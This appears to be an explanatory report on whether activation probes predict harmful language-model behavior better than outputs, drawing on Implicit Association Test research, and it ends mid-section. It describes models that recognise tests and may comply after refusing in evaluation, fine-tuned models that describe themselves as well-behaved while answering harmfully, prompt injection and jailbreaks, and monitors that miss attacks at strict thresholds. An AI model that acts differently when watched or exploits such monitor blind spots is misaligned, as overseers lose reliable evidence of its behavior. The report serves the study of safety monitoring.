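# Can internal activation measures predict harmful model behavior better than outputs?

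## What is being compared, and what would count as predicting better?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and be honest with users, and they check the result mainly by reading what a model writes. They send it harmful requests and count the refusals, or they give it a task on which it could cheat, then read the transcript (the visible text of the interaction).

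A second source of evidence is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can record these and search them for signs of what the model will do. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google already uses monitors based on activations to catch misuse of its public Gemini models. This report compares how well two kinds of score predict harmful behavior: internal measures, computed from activations, and output measures, computed from the model's writing.

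Outputs can mislead in at least two ways. First, a model may refuse in a test and comply later in real use, and models can often tell the two apart. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of records from every group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

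It is less clear whether models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests. Adding a sentence saying that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%. But a sentence saying that the situation was real lowered it more, to 12.2%, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that models behave well only when tested. An earlier study, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models.

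Reading the model's remarks about being tested is not enough either. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified 5,000 internal units in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity changed when the model wrote that it suspected a test. Holding those units at their ordinary level nearly eliminated the remarks and also reduced refusals, even in responses that had never contained such a remark. The remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because the same units also directly make the model more likely to refuse.

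A model may also describe itself wrongly. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) trained six copies of one model, each on a narrow set of bad material such as insecure code or risky financial advice, and then asked each copy whether a description of a well-behaved AI system or a misbehaving one fitted it better. The three copies trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the well-behaved description every time. But when asked each of 350 test questions ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

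Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, who may not report their prejudices or may not know they have them. They built implicit measures, the best known being the Implicit Association Test, to infer attitudes from performance on a task instead of asking. Their standards for judging these tests also apply well to activation measures. The behavior a measure is supposed to predict, called the criterion, must be recorded separately from the measure. Scores must also be stable when the test is repeated (test-retest reliability), and the measure should improve on existing ones.

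### Activations and probes

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises every token's list using information from earlier tokens. An activation is the list for one token at one layer, and in current models it usually holds thousands of numbers.

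An activation can reflect only the tokens up to that point, so it matters where a researcher reads it. The last token of a request is the first point where an activation can reflect the whole request. Chat software then adds a few fixed tokens that open the model's turn, and the model produces the first token of its reply from the last of these. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, take readings at both points, because an activation at the end of the request may mostly reflect the request's content, while one just before the reply may reflect the coming answer.

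A probe turns an activation into a single score. Suppose a researcher has a few hundred requests and records one activation, *a*, for each. The researcher labels a request *y* = 1 if the model went on to give a harmful answer and *y* = 0 if it did not. The usual probe is a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | a) = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w · a multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ converts it into a probability. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to minimize the average penalty across examples, where the penalty is −log p for an example with y = 1 and −log(1 − p) for an example with y = 0. The language model doesn't change during this training. The researcher then scores the probe on examples that weren't used to train it.

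Studies vary a good deal in how they apply this basic method. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) first compresses each activation to 50 numbers, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorize a small training set. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations from all layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and averages the score over neighboring tokens, so that one odd token cannot set off an alarm. Probes also add very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes a few hundred thousand operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters to read the text would take about 8 billion operations per token.

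Some internal measures start from sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a feature, and people can often interpret it by reading the texts in which it is active. A researcher can use the strength of one feature as a score, or train a probe on the strengths of many.

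### What outputs already offer

The simplest alternative to a probe is to treat a model's refusal as a sign that the request is harmful. Mishra and colleagues tested this with 15 models on requests chosen for their misleading wording. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

Text monitors classify a prompt or transcript from its words alone. The simplest count words. Others are language models, either specially trained to classify harmful content or general models such as GPT-4.1 prompted to do so. Chan and colleagues also used seven computer science graduate students as human readers. Any comparison depends heavily on the strength of the text monitor, since a probe that outperforms a word counter may still do worse than a capable model with a good prompt.

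The most direct output measure is sampled behavior, which means running the model many times and counting how often it misbehaves. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of misconduct in those replies to forecast the rate after release. Across 60 pairs of a misconduct category and a model release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some forecasts were far off, however. GPT-5.4 sometimes used the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and the method predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. Over all 20 categories tracked for GPT-5.4, the method also did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Internal measures used to predict a model's behavior have to be compared with that assumption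 as well.

Self-description requires only asking the model a question. The copies that Weckauff and colleagues trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice identified with the misbehaving system in 96% to 100% of trials, so self-description provides some information, though evidently not for every kind of training.

### Three forecasts

Studies in this field predict quite different things, and success at one says little about another.

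A forecast made from a prompt predicts whether the model's answer will be harmful, using only what is available before the model writes anything. In a fair comparison, the text monitor is given only the prompt.

A monitor can also forecast later, predicting how a response will end after the model has produced some of its reasoning or actions. Chan and colleagues read activations after 20 sentences of reasoning and tried to predict answers that came up to 50 sentences later. At this stage a monitor can easily end up detecting harm instead of forecasting it, because the partial response may already contain the harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 invented records of step-by-step conduct, guards against this by ending every record before the first openly unethical step.

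When an audit is used to predict a model's later behavior, the prediction is about the model as a whole. The auditor examines the model before release, and the prediction is judged by what the model does in use over the following weeks. Each model therefore counts as one case, even if it answers a thousand prompts. A study of six fine-tuned copies has only six cases from which to learn how an internal measure relates to behavior.

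In all three, the criterion needs as much care as the measure. Nayan and colleagues scored the same set of answers twice, once by searching for key phrases and once with a language model as judge. Across 140 combinations of model and framing change, they found one significant effect with the phrase search and 21 with the judge.

### Recognizing harm, predicting behavior, improving on outputs

A result that appears to show prediction may support any of three claims: that activations can identify a harmful prompt, that they can predict the model's behavior, or that they can improve on predictions made from outputs.

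Take 1,000 requests, all harmful, of which a model answers 300. A monitor that recognizes harm perfectly gives all 1,000 the same verdict. It is faultless as a detector of harmful requests and useless for telling which 300 the model will answer. Mishra and colleagues write the score of an internal monitor for a request *x* as a mixture:

s(x) = a · J(x) + b · P(x) + noise

J is a judgment of how harmful the request is, P is the model's inclination to refuse it, and a and b are their weights. (This *a* is unrelated to the activation above.) In a well-trained model, J and P usually rise together, so good detection results on ordinary data cannot show which of them the monitor is using. They diverge on answered requests, the harmful ones that the model complies with. A score that consists mostly of P stays low on these requests, because a disguise that weakens the inclination to refuse also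 lowers the score. To predict an answered request, a monitor would need to measure both quantities and find J high and P low.

An internal measure improves prediction if adding it to the output measures makes the predictions more accurate, a gain that psychologists call incremental validity. To test for this gain, researchers can fit one predictor on the output measures alone and another on the output and internal measures together, then compare the two on new cases. An internal measure can predict well and still add nothing if the text already contains the same useful information. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that hidden states reveal misconduct that a model does not put into words. It also cites recent studies in which predictors that used activations did not consistently improve on text.

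There is a theoretical reason for some caution. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a fixed model computes its activations from its input, so anyone who has the complete input and the model could in principle recompute them. In the language of information theory, the activation *A* carries no information about the behavior *Y* beyond the observable text *O*:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

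A probe can therefore outperform a particular reader with limits, but not an ideal one. Probes can still be very useful, because every actual text monitor is limited by skill, training data and cost. But saying that a probe "adds to the text" always means that it adds to a particular text monitor, and Gao asks that this monitor have the same stretch of text as the probe at the same moment.

Cunningham and colleagues found such a gain. On about 7,000 attempts to extract information about weapons of mass destruction, a probe combined with a small text monitor let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The pair also did better than two text monitors combined, apparently because the probe's errors overlapped less with the text monitor's. The researchers chose the pair's weights on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well. Because the pair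 was better at recognizing harmful exchanges as they were being written, the result supports incremental validity for detection, but it doesn't show whether a probe would also improve forecasting.

### Scores, alarms and rare events

The most common summary of a monitor's quality is AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

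AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ · P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of the positive and the negative case. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is convenient because it requires no threshold, but this is also a weakness, since a monitor in use must have one. At a given threshold, recall (the share of harmful cases the monitor flags) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags) also matter.

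The practical meaning of these numbers depends on the base rate, or how common harmful cases are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests end in harmful completions, and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which makes 999 false alarms. Only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms are correct. The same effect occurs in medical screening. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of mammograms that detect 80% of breast cancers and clear 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with one positive result have it.

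A base rate of 100 in 100,000 is, if anything, high. Williams and colleagues counted 110.2 replies with disallowed sexual content per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, but 39.0 with hateful content and 3.7 in the self-harm category. The table shows how the same monitor would perform on 100,000 cases at three base rates.

| Harmful cases in 100,000 | Right alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
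|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (a balanced benchmark) | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 100 (the example above) | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 3.7 (self-harm, GPT-5.4) | 3.3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Many experiments use data close to the top row, and their headline figures do not apply to the lower rows. Developers who run monitors on real traffic accept false-alarm rates far below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. If the monitor in the example kept the same recall at that setting, nearly half of its alarms would be correct.

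A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per occasion or per task. A monitor has many occasions to raise an alarm while an AI agent works through a long task. Gao calculates that with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of ten independent occasions, 40% of harmless tasks would set off at least one alarm.

A high AUROC does not guarantee good performance at a strict threshold, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Gao tested whether a probe could predict if an agent would follow a malicious instruction planted in a tool result the agent had just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction. Gao had required at least 40 such cases in advance and so calls the test too small for a firm conclusion, but missing all 38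 is hard to explain by bad luck alone.

For the same reason, recall figures from two monitors are of little use unless the false-alarm rates match. Any monitor catches more if it flags more. Suppose a probe catches 90% of harmful cases while flagging 10% of harmless ones, and a text monitor catches 70% while flagging 1%. In the stream of 100,000 requests, the probe would catch 20 more harmful completions but raise 8,991 more false alarms. These figures don't show which monitor ranks cases better. To find out, one can adjust one monitor's threshold until the false-alarm rates match, then compare recall. Refusals have no threshold to adjust, so Mishra and colleagues set the probe to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused, then count the harmful requests caught by the probe and by refusals.

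The two methods must also be matched on the same harmless cases, and those cases must resemble the ones the monitor will be used on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming.

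## How well did implicit attitude measures predict what people do?

In 1998 the psychologists Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which is used to infer a person's attitudes from how quickly they sort words and pictures. Many researchers hoped it would reveal attitudes people could not or would not report, and so predict behavior, especially discrimination, better than questionnaires.

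The IAT quickly became influential outside psychology. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, report that expert witnesses in American courts cited IAT research as evidence that unconscious bias causes employment discrimination, and that training programs for judges drew on it. These uses assume that IAT scores predict how people behave outside the laboratory.

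### How the test works

In an IAT about race, faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts each with one of two keys. A typical test has five stages:

1. The person practices sorting faces, pressing the left key for White faces and the right key for Black faces.
2. The person practices sorting words, pressing left for pleasant words and right for unpleasant ones.
3. The two tasks are now mixed. The left key is for White faces and pleasant words, and the right key is for Black faces and unpleasant words.
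4. The keys for the faces change sides, and the person practices the new arrangement.
5. The tasks are mixed again, but now Black faces share a key with pleasant words and White faces share one with unpleasant words.

Some people get the two mixed stages in the opposite order, because practice with one pairing can make the other harder. A person who sorts faster in stage 3 than in stage 5 seems to associate White faces with pleasant words more readily than Black faces. The usual score, called D, is the difference between the average response times, divided by the standard deviation of that person's own response times:

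D = (average time in stage 5 − average time in stage 3) / standard deviation

Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in stage 3 and 850 in stage 5, with a standard deviation of 300, has a D of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow and erratic responders from getting extreme scores just because all their differences are larger. A D of zero means the pairings made no difference to average response time. The score is relative, so it cannot distinguish warmth toward one group from coldness toward the other.

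### What the meta-analyses found

Several teams have pooled studies that compare IAT scores with separately recorded behavior. Their main statistic is the correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly.

The first large meta-analysis was encouraging. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) pooled 122 research reports with 184 samples and 14,900 people, on topics from consumer choices and voting to drug use and race. IAT scores had an average correlation of 0.274 with behavior, judgments and physiological reactions. Explicit measures, available for 156 of the samples, did better at 0.361, though their results varied much more. But in 32 samples concerning behavior between Black and White people, the IAT did better, at 0.236 against 0.117. The IAT's supporters had hoped for this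 result, because people have reason to disguise their views on race. Each kind of measure also improved on predictions from the other.

However, the comparison depended on how good the questionnaires were. Oswald and colleagues point out that two earlier meta-analyses had found correlations of 0.24 and 0.26 between questionnaires about prejudice and behavior, about twice the correlation for questionnaires in the IAT studies. If the questionnaires in the IAT studies had done as well, the IAT would not have predicted behavior better than they did on any topic. The IAT's lead on race may therefore have come partly from weak questionnaires. Oswald and colleagues also acknowledge that no questionnaire might have predicted the particular behaviors in these studies any better.

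Some of the best-known individual studies were also fragile. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* (Blanton et al., 2009) reanalyzed the data from two influential experiments on implicit bias and discrimination. Adding IAT scores reduced prediction errors only slightly, and the results changed with the statistical model, the treatment of outliers and the reliability of the people who rated the behavior. In one of the experiments, the participants' behavior favored Black people.

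Oswald and colleagues then carried out a meta-analysis restricted to race and ethnicity. They included every correlation they could find between an IAT and something that arguably measured discrimination, about 300 from 86 samples. The average correlation was 0.14 for the IAT and 0.12 for explicit measures. Adding either kind of measure to a model that already included the other explained at most 2.0% more of the variation in behavior in the studies of race, and at most 5.4% more in those of ethnicity.

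The results by type of behavior also fit poorly with theories of automatic bias. Many theorists expected implicit measures to best predict small, spontaneous acts that people find hard to control, such as facial expressions and posture. The IAT's correlation with such acts was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Its correlation with brain activity was 0.42, but that figure came from eight samples totaling 447 people, and Oswald and colleagues do not regard brain scans as behavior.

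### Which correlations should count?

Greenwald and two colleagues who had helped to develop research on the IAT replied in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015). They traced most of the disagreement to which correlations each meta-analysis included. The 2009 team had included a correlation only if standard theory or the study's authors gave a reason to expect it. The 100 correlations that appeared in the same form in both meta-analyses averaged 0.259. The 52 that Oswald and colleagues had counted but the 2009 rule excluded averaged 0.025. Applying the 2009 rule to the newer dataset raised its average from 0.132 to 0.177, or to 0.204 for studies of Black-White race alone.

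Many of the disputed correlations (33) concerned how people treated White individuals. These averaged −0.02, and the original researchers had generally not expected the IAT to predict this behavior. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek concede that they had no strong theoretical reason not to expect it, because a race IAT depends on reactions to White faces as much as to Black ones. They call both rules justifiable.

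Fuller (2021) agrees in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?* that neither rule is clearly better. The narrower rule avoids diluting the average with behaviors that nobody expected the test to predict. But it relies on researchers having formed their expectations before they saw the results, and a researcher who finds a correlation can easily write the paper as if they had predicted it. The broader average seems safer for deciding whether to use the test on a new behavior.

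### Varied results, small samples and measurement error

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, including Greenwald and Banaji, published a much larger meta-analysis in 2019, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*. It combined 217 research reports with 36,071 people and covered behavior toward groups defined by race, gender, age, sexuality, illness and other characteristics. The average correlation between implicit test scores and behavior was 0.10.

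Kurdi and colleagues emphasized the variation around that average more than the average itself. They estimated that 90% of true correlations in this field would lie between −0.14 and 0.32. So in some settings people with more biased scores would discriminate slightly less, and in others the test would predict behavior about as well as a good questionnaire.

Most of the studies were far too small to tell these cases apart. The median sample had 40 people, enough to reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.43. If the true correlation were the average that Oswald and colleagues had found, a study of 40 people would detect it about 14% of the time. Kurdi and colleagues write that many of the studies should never have been undertaken. They found no sign that researchers had withheld unfavorable results, and unpublished correlations were, if anything, a little higher than published ones.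 Even so, any study this small that reports a clear effect has probably overestimated it.

Measurement error causes a subtler problem for claims of incremental validity. Suppose people have only one attitude toward a group, and two tests each measure it imperfectly. Each test correlates with the attitude at 0.77, and the attitude correlates with behavior at 0.30. Either test alone then explains about 5.3% of the variation in behavior, and the two together explain about 6.7%. The second test improves the prediction because averaging two noisy scores cancels some of the noise. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that the second test measures a separate, hidden attitude.

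Kurdi and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates how much of each score is error. Even with this correction, implicit and explicit measures each contributed separately to predicting behavior, with standardized weights of 0.14 and 0.11, respectively. (A weight of 0.14 means that behavior shifts by 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the measure, with the other measure held constant.) These weights are uncertain because only 20% of the studies reported how consistent their implicit measure was, and only 33% did so for their explicit measure. The team filled in the missing figures with plausible values.

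*On the Relationship Between Indirect Measures of Black Versus White Racial Attitudes and Discriminatory Outcomes* (Axt, Mitchell, Tetlock, Uhlmann and others, 2025) was designed to avoid many of these problems. Critics of the IAT worked on it with researchers who had defended the test. They gave 2,114 White Americans several implicit measures, explicit measures and laboratory tasks in which people could discriminate. After allowing for measurement error, implicit attitudes correlated with explicit ones at 0.41 and predicted behavior with a weight of about 0.16.

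Whether this shows a separate implicit attitude is still disputed. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a critique on a psychology blog, points out that two of the four implicit tests contributed very little to the estimate. The other two were nearly identical versions of the IAT. A person may score similarly on both because of how they handle this kind of sorting task, and the published model did not account for that. A model that did account for it and assumed only one underlying attitude fitted the data very well. Another alternative model gave a correlation of 0.74 between implicit and explicit attitudes (95% interval 0.56 to 0.92), which would mean that the two overlap heavily but are not the same.

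### One person and many people

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in behavior that a measure explains, so a correlation of 0.274 explains about 7.5%. The table also gives the percentage of people above the median on the measure who are also above the median on the behavior. Chance alone would give 50%. The calculation of this percentage assumes that scores and behavior both follow a normal distribution.

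| Result | Correlation | Variation explained | High scorers who are also high on the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT, all groups (Kurdi and colleagues) | 0.10 | 1.0% | 53% |
| IAT, race and ethnicity (Oswald and colleagues) | 0.14 | 2.0% | 54% |
| IAT, Black-White behavior (2009) | 0.236 | 5.6% | 58% |
| IAT, all topics (2009) | 0.274 | 7.5% | 59% |
| Explicit measures, all topics (2009) | 0.361 | 13.0% | 62% |

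Even the most favorable IAT correlation, 0.274, is of little use for predicting one person's behavior, because knowing someone's score reduces the typical prediction error by only about 4%. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, who are among the IAT's main defenders, warn that using it to pick out people likely to discriminate would misclassify too many people, because its predictions are weak and a person's score changes considerably between tests. Kurdi and colleagues also advise against using it to decide whom to hire.

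The same correlation is much more informative about large groups, because individual differences that the test misses tend to cancel out. If 2,000 people were split into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half on the IAT, a correlation of 0.274 would mean that the halves' average behavior differed by about 0.44 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.09. An investigator could be confident that the halves behaved differently on average and still have very little idea how any one member would behave.

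Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that small correlations can matter for society. Their main example is a hypothetical police department in New York City, where officers stopped Black people at a higher rate than White people. Using the correlation from Oswald and colleagues, they estimate that the difference would shrink by 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7% of all stops, if every officer scored one standard deviation below the IAT average instead of one standard deviation above it.

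The estimate rests on generous assumptions. It uses the variation in stops among 76 precincts as a stand-in for the variation among officers, and it compares two extreme situations, since no real department has officers who all score alike. It also assumes that changing officers' scores would change their stops, which a correlation cannot establish.

Their second argument is that small disadvantages accumulate. If members of one group have a 99% chance of getting through each encounter unharmed, and members of another group have a 98% chance, the gap between the groups grows from 1 percentage point after one encounter to 17.4 after 25 (0.99²⁵ is about 0.778 and 0.98²⁵ about 0.603). The arithmetic is sound and shows that small differences in treatment can do serious harm, but it doesn't depend on the IAT. The correlation in this example, 0.041, is between a person's group and how others treat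 that person, whereas the correlations in the meta-analyses are between a person's test score and how that person treats others. So even if discrimination were severe, the IAT could still be poor at showing who is responsible for it.

Fuller defends the practical importance of the small correlations by comparing them with others. The correlation between taking ibuprofen and relief from headache pain is also about 0.14, and few people would call the drug useless. Tests of general mental ability, however, correlate with job performance at 0.28 to 0.38. These tests are a closer comparison because the IAT was also supposed to predict individual behavior, which requires distinguishing between people, while a drug can be worth taking even if it helps only some of them.

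### Matching the measure to the behavior

Psychologists had found weak links between attitudes and behavior long before the IAT. In the 1970s, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that many of these links were weak because the attitude measured didn't closely match the behavior. According to their correspondence principle, a measure predicts behavior best when both concern the same action, target, context and time. To predict whether a manager will invite Muslim applicants to interviews next month, a question about doing exactly that should work better than a question about the manager's feelings toward Muslims in general.

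By this standard, much of the IAT research was poorly designed. One study in the meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues related implicit attitudes about race to tobacco use. Another, with a much closer match, related how strongly students associated themselves with science to whether they planned to take mathematics classes. The questionnaires were often no better matched. Oswald and colleagues wanted to grade them for correspondence but gave up because nearly all would have received low grades.

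There is some evidence that the IAT predicts behavior better when the test and the behavior match closely, but this evidence is weaker than it may appear. Kurdi and colleagues found that the expected correlation rose from 0.05 in studies with a poor match to 0.14 in studies with a good one. But the difference was no longer reliable when a coder who had not seen the results graded the studies. The first coders may have rated the match higher when they knew the test had predicted behavior. For explicit measures, the pattern held up with the blind coder.

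The same meta-analysis also found an average correlation of 0.37 in 13 studies selected for five features at once. These studies closely matched the attitude measure to the behavior, set out to study prediction, used a standard IAT or one particular variant, had people sort words with opposite meanings, and compared how people treated two groups. *Six Lessons for a Cogent Science of Implicit Bias and Its Criticism* (Gawronski, 2019) cites the correlation as the effect of high correspondence, which is only the first of these features. The 13 studies supplied only 24 of the 2,240 correlations in the dataset, and the 95% interval ran from 0.18 to 0.54. The result is a good reason to run larger studies with these features, but it is not yet a reliable estimate of what they would find.

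Correspondence also affects how to interpret incremental validity. Researchers often compared an implicit test that used photographs of faces with a questionnaire about social policy or about groups in general. If adding the implicit test improved the prediction, that could be because it was implicit or because it was about faces. Gawronski illustrates this with the affect misattribution procedure, an implicit test in which a face appears briefly and the person then judges how pleasant an unfamiliar symbol is. Racial bias on this test correlated at 0.45 with bias in the same people's open ratings of the faces, but had no reliable correlation with their stated feelings toward Black and White people in general (−0.09). The two explicit measures were also almost unrelated to each other (0.07). A researcher who compared the implicit test only with the general question would have seen signs of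 a hidden attitude, although people were willing to express much the same reaction when asked about the faces.

### The case for asking people directly

People can predict their IAT results fairly well, which suggests that they have some awareness of what the test measures. In studies Gawronski describes, people predicted their scores on several IATs about different social groups before taking them. The median correlation between a person's predicted and actual pattern of scores was about 0.65, and the finding held even for people with no experience of the test. Many visitors to the IAT's public website are surprised by their results, but Gawronski suggests this may be because the site's labels, such as a "strong preference," are harsher than the words people would choose for the same score. People may still not know where their reactions come from or how these affect their behavior.

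Evidence has also weakened for the other original claim about the IAT, that it would expose attitudes people were unwilling to report. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues had found that explicit measures predicted behavior less well on socially sensitive topics. Kurdi and colleagues found no such effect in a larger collection of studies, but those studies all concerned behavior toward social groups, so they left out the least sensitive topics, such as consumer choices.

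Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, concluded that self-reports are usually the better choice. They argued that researchers often turn to implicit measures because of mistaken beliefs about the faults of self-reports, and that self-reports have strengths that implicit measures cannot yet match. They also recommended using self-reports more carefully. One way is to give the self-report the same content and format as the implicit measure, so that the two differ mainly in whether the question is direct.

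The psychologist David Moreau objected that stable scores are an advantage only when measuring stable traits, and that implicit measures might capture passing states better. In their *Reply to ‘Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs’* (2025), Corneille and Gawronski agreed about traits, but said that researchers often use implicit measures to predict later behavior, where stability does matter, and that good questionnaires for passing states already exist. They knew of no evidence that implicit measures detect such states better. Moreau accepted that self-reports predict better but thought the comparison unfair, because implicit measures usually target broader and less conscious attitudes. Corneille and Gawronski replied that breadth is not obviously an advantage and that the evidence does not show these attitudes to be unconscious. Their argument applies to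 the IAT and similar tests, but not to every measure based on response times.

### Do implicit measures track situations instead of people?

Defenders of implicit measures argue that critics hold them to the wrong standard. Jost (2019), in *The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT*, says that many objections treat the IAT like a test of intelligence, a clinical diagnosis or a measurement of height. In his view, attitudes depend on context and reflect the surrounding culture as well as the person. If so, a score that changes with the situation may reflect a real change in attitude.

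Gawronski argues that no major theory implies that implicit measures should predict all behavior strongly. According to most, implicit measures should predict behavior best when people act quickly, are distracted or have little motivation to control themselves, and explicit measures should predict it best when people have time to think. Averaging over all these conditions would produce a small positive correlation, which is what the meta-analyses found. Individual experiments that compared such conditions directly have often supported the theories.

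Comparisons across studies have not shown that implicit measures predict spontaneous behavior better than controlled behavior. Kurdi and colleagues found that the IAT predicted both about equally well, while explicit measures did better as behavior became more controlled. Gawronski suggests that researchers often record spontaneous behavior with a single crude observation, which would hide a real advantage for implicit measures. That is plausible, but if so, the theories still need a direct test with equally reliable records of both kinds of behavior.

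Another defense uses average IAT scores to predict outcomes for whole regions or countries instead of individuals. In 2017 the psychologists Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg drew attention to studies that take this approach. Kurdi and colleagues describe two such findings. Girls do worse in mathematics relative to boys in countries with stronger implicit gender stereotypes, and American police use more lethal force against Black people in regions with higher implicit racial bias. These correlations tend to be larger than those for individuals. One interpretation is that the scores reflect features of a place, such as segregation or the images people see every day, which affect everyone living there to some degree.

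Averaging by region would also produce larger correlations for a purely statistical reason. Suppose the same regional influence accounts for 2% of the variation in people's scores and 2% of the variation in their behavior, and the rest of the variation is unrelated. Among individuals, scores and behavior would correlate at only 0.02. But if a researcher averaged 1,000 people in each region, nearly all the individual variation would cancel out, and the regional averages would correlate at about 0.95. A test can therefore correlate strongly with behavior across regions even if it barely predicts what individuals do.

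It also leaves the cause uncertain, because regions that differ in average bias differ in many other ways, including wealth, policing and history. Kurdi and colleagues cite a finding that American states with a larger share of Black residents have higher average implicit bias, which is surprising if one expects contact between groups to reduce prejudice. They recommend testing the same people repeatedly in different situations to separate the influence of the place from that of the person.

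## Can activations at the end of a prompt show whether a jailbreak will succeed?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Many attempts fail, and whether one works depends on the model, the request and the kind of attack. If developers could predict which attempts would succeed, they could block those and leave the rest to the model's refusals. The end of the prompt, just before the model starts to write, is a natural place to look for signs that a jailbreak will succeed.

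### What the probe learns to predict

Research on the Implicit Association Test suggested that a measure predicts behavior best when it closely matches that behavior. For a probe, the match depends on its training labels. Many jailbreak detectors learn to separate jailbreaks, or harmful prompts in general, from harmless ones. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which presents one such detector, explicitly does not address whether a prompt produces a harmful answer. To predict whether it will, a probe needs training labels that come from the model's responses.

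Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, drew this distinction for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is processing, such as a web page. They trained one probe to detect an injection and another to predict whether the model would follow it, and their system blocks an input only if both probes flag it. Both probes were trained on the same measurements, which compare how much attention the last token gives to the developer's instructions and to the outside material. These measurements are internal but are not activations in this report's sense. Across six open models, the system detected injections almost perfectly and blocked considerably fewer of those the model would have resisted anyway.

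An attack's presence and its success can also become visible at different layers of a model. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) used 300 test queries, some containing injections. In Qwen3-4B, a probe could detect an injection in the early layers, but intervening on activations before layer 19 almost never changed whether the model complied.

A probe can therefore detect harmful prompts almost perfectly and still predict poorly whether a jailbreak will succeed. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), harm probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.990 on every model. But on a set of 70 harmful prompts, 29 of which the model answered, the harm score predicted which ones it would answer with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer.

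Predicting harm and compliance separately may help. *SafeSwitch* (2025) combines a probe for unsafe prompts with a probe for compliance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the pair reached an F1 score above 85% before the model had written anything. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught. A single probe trained to predict unsafe responses directly did at least 4% worse. But some of the pair's success comes from recognizing harmless prompts, which is easier than telling a successful attack from a failed one.

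### Probes trained on success

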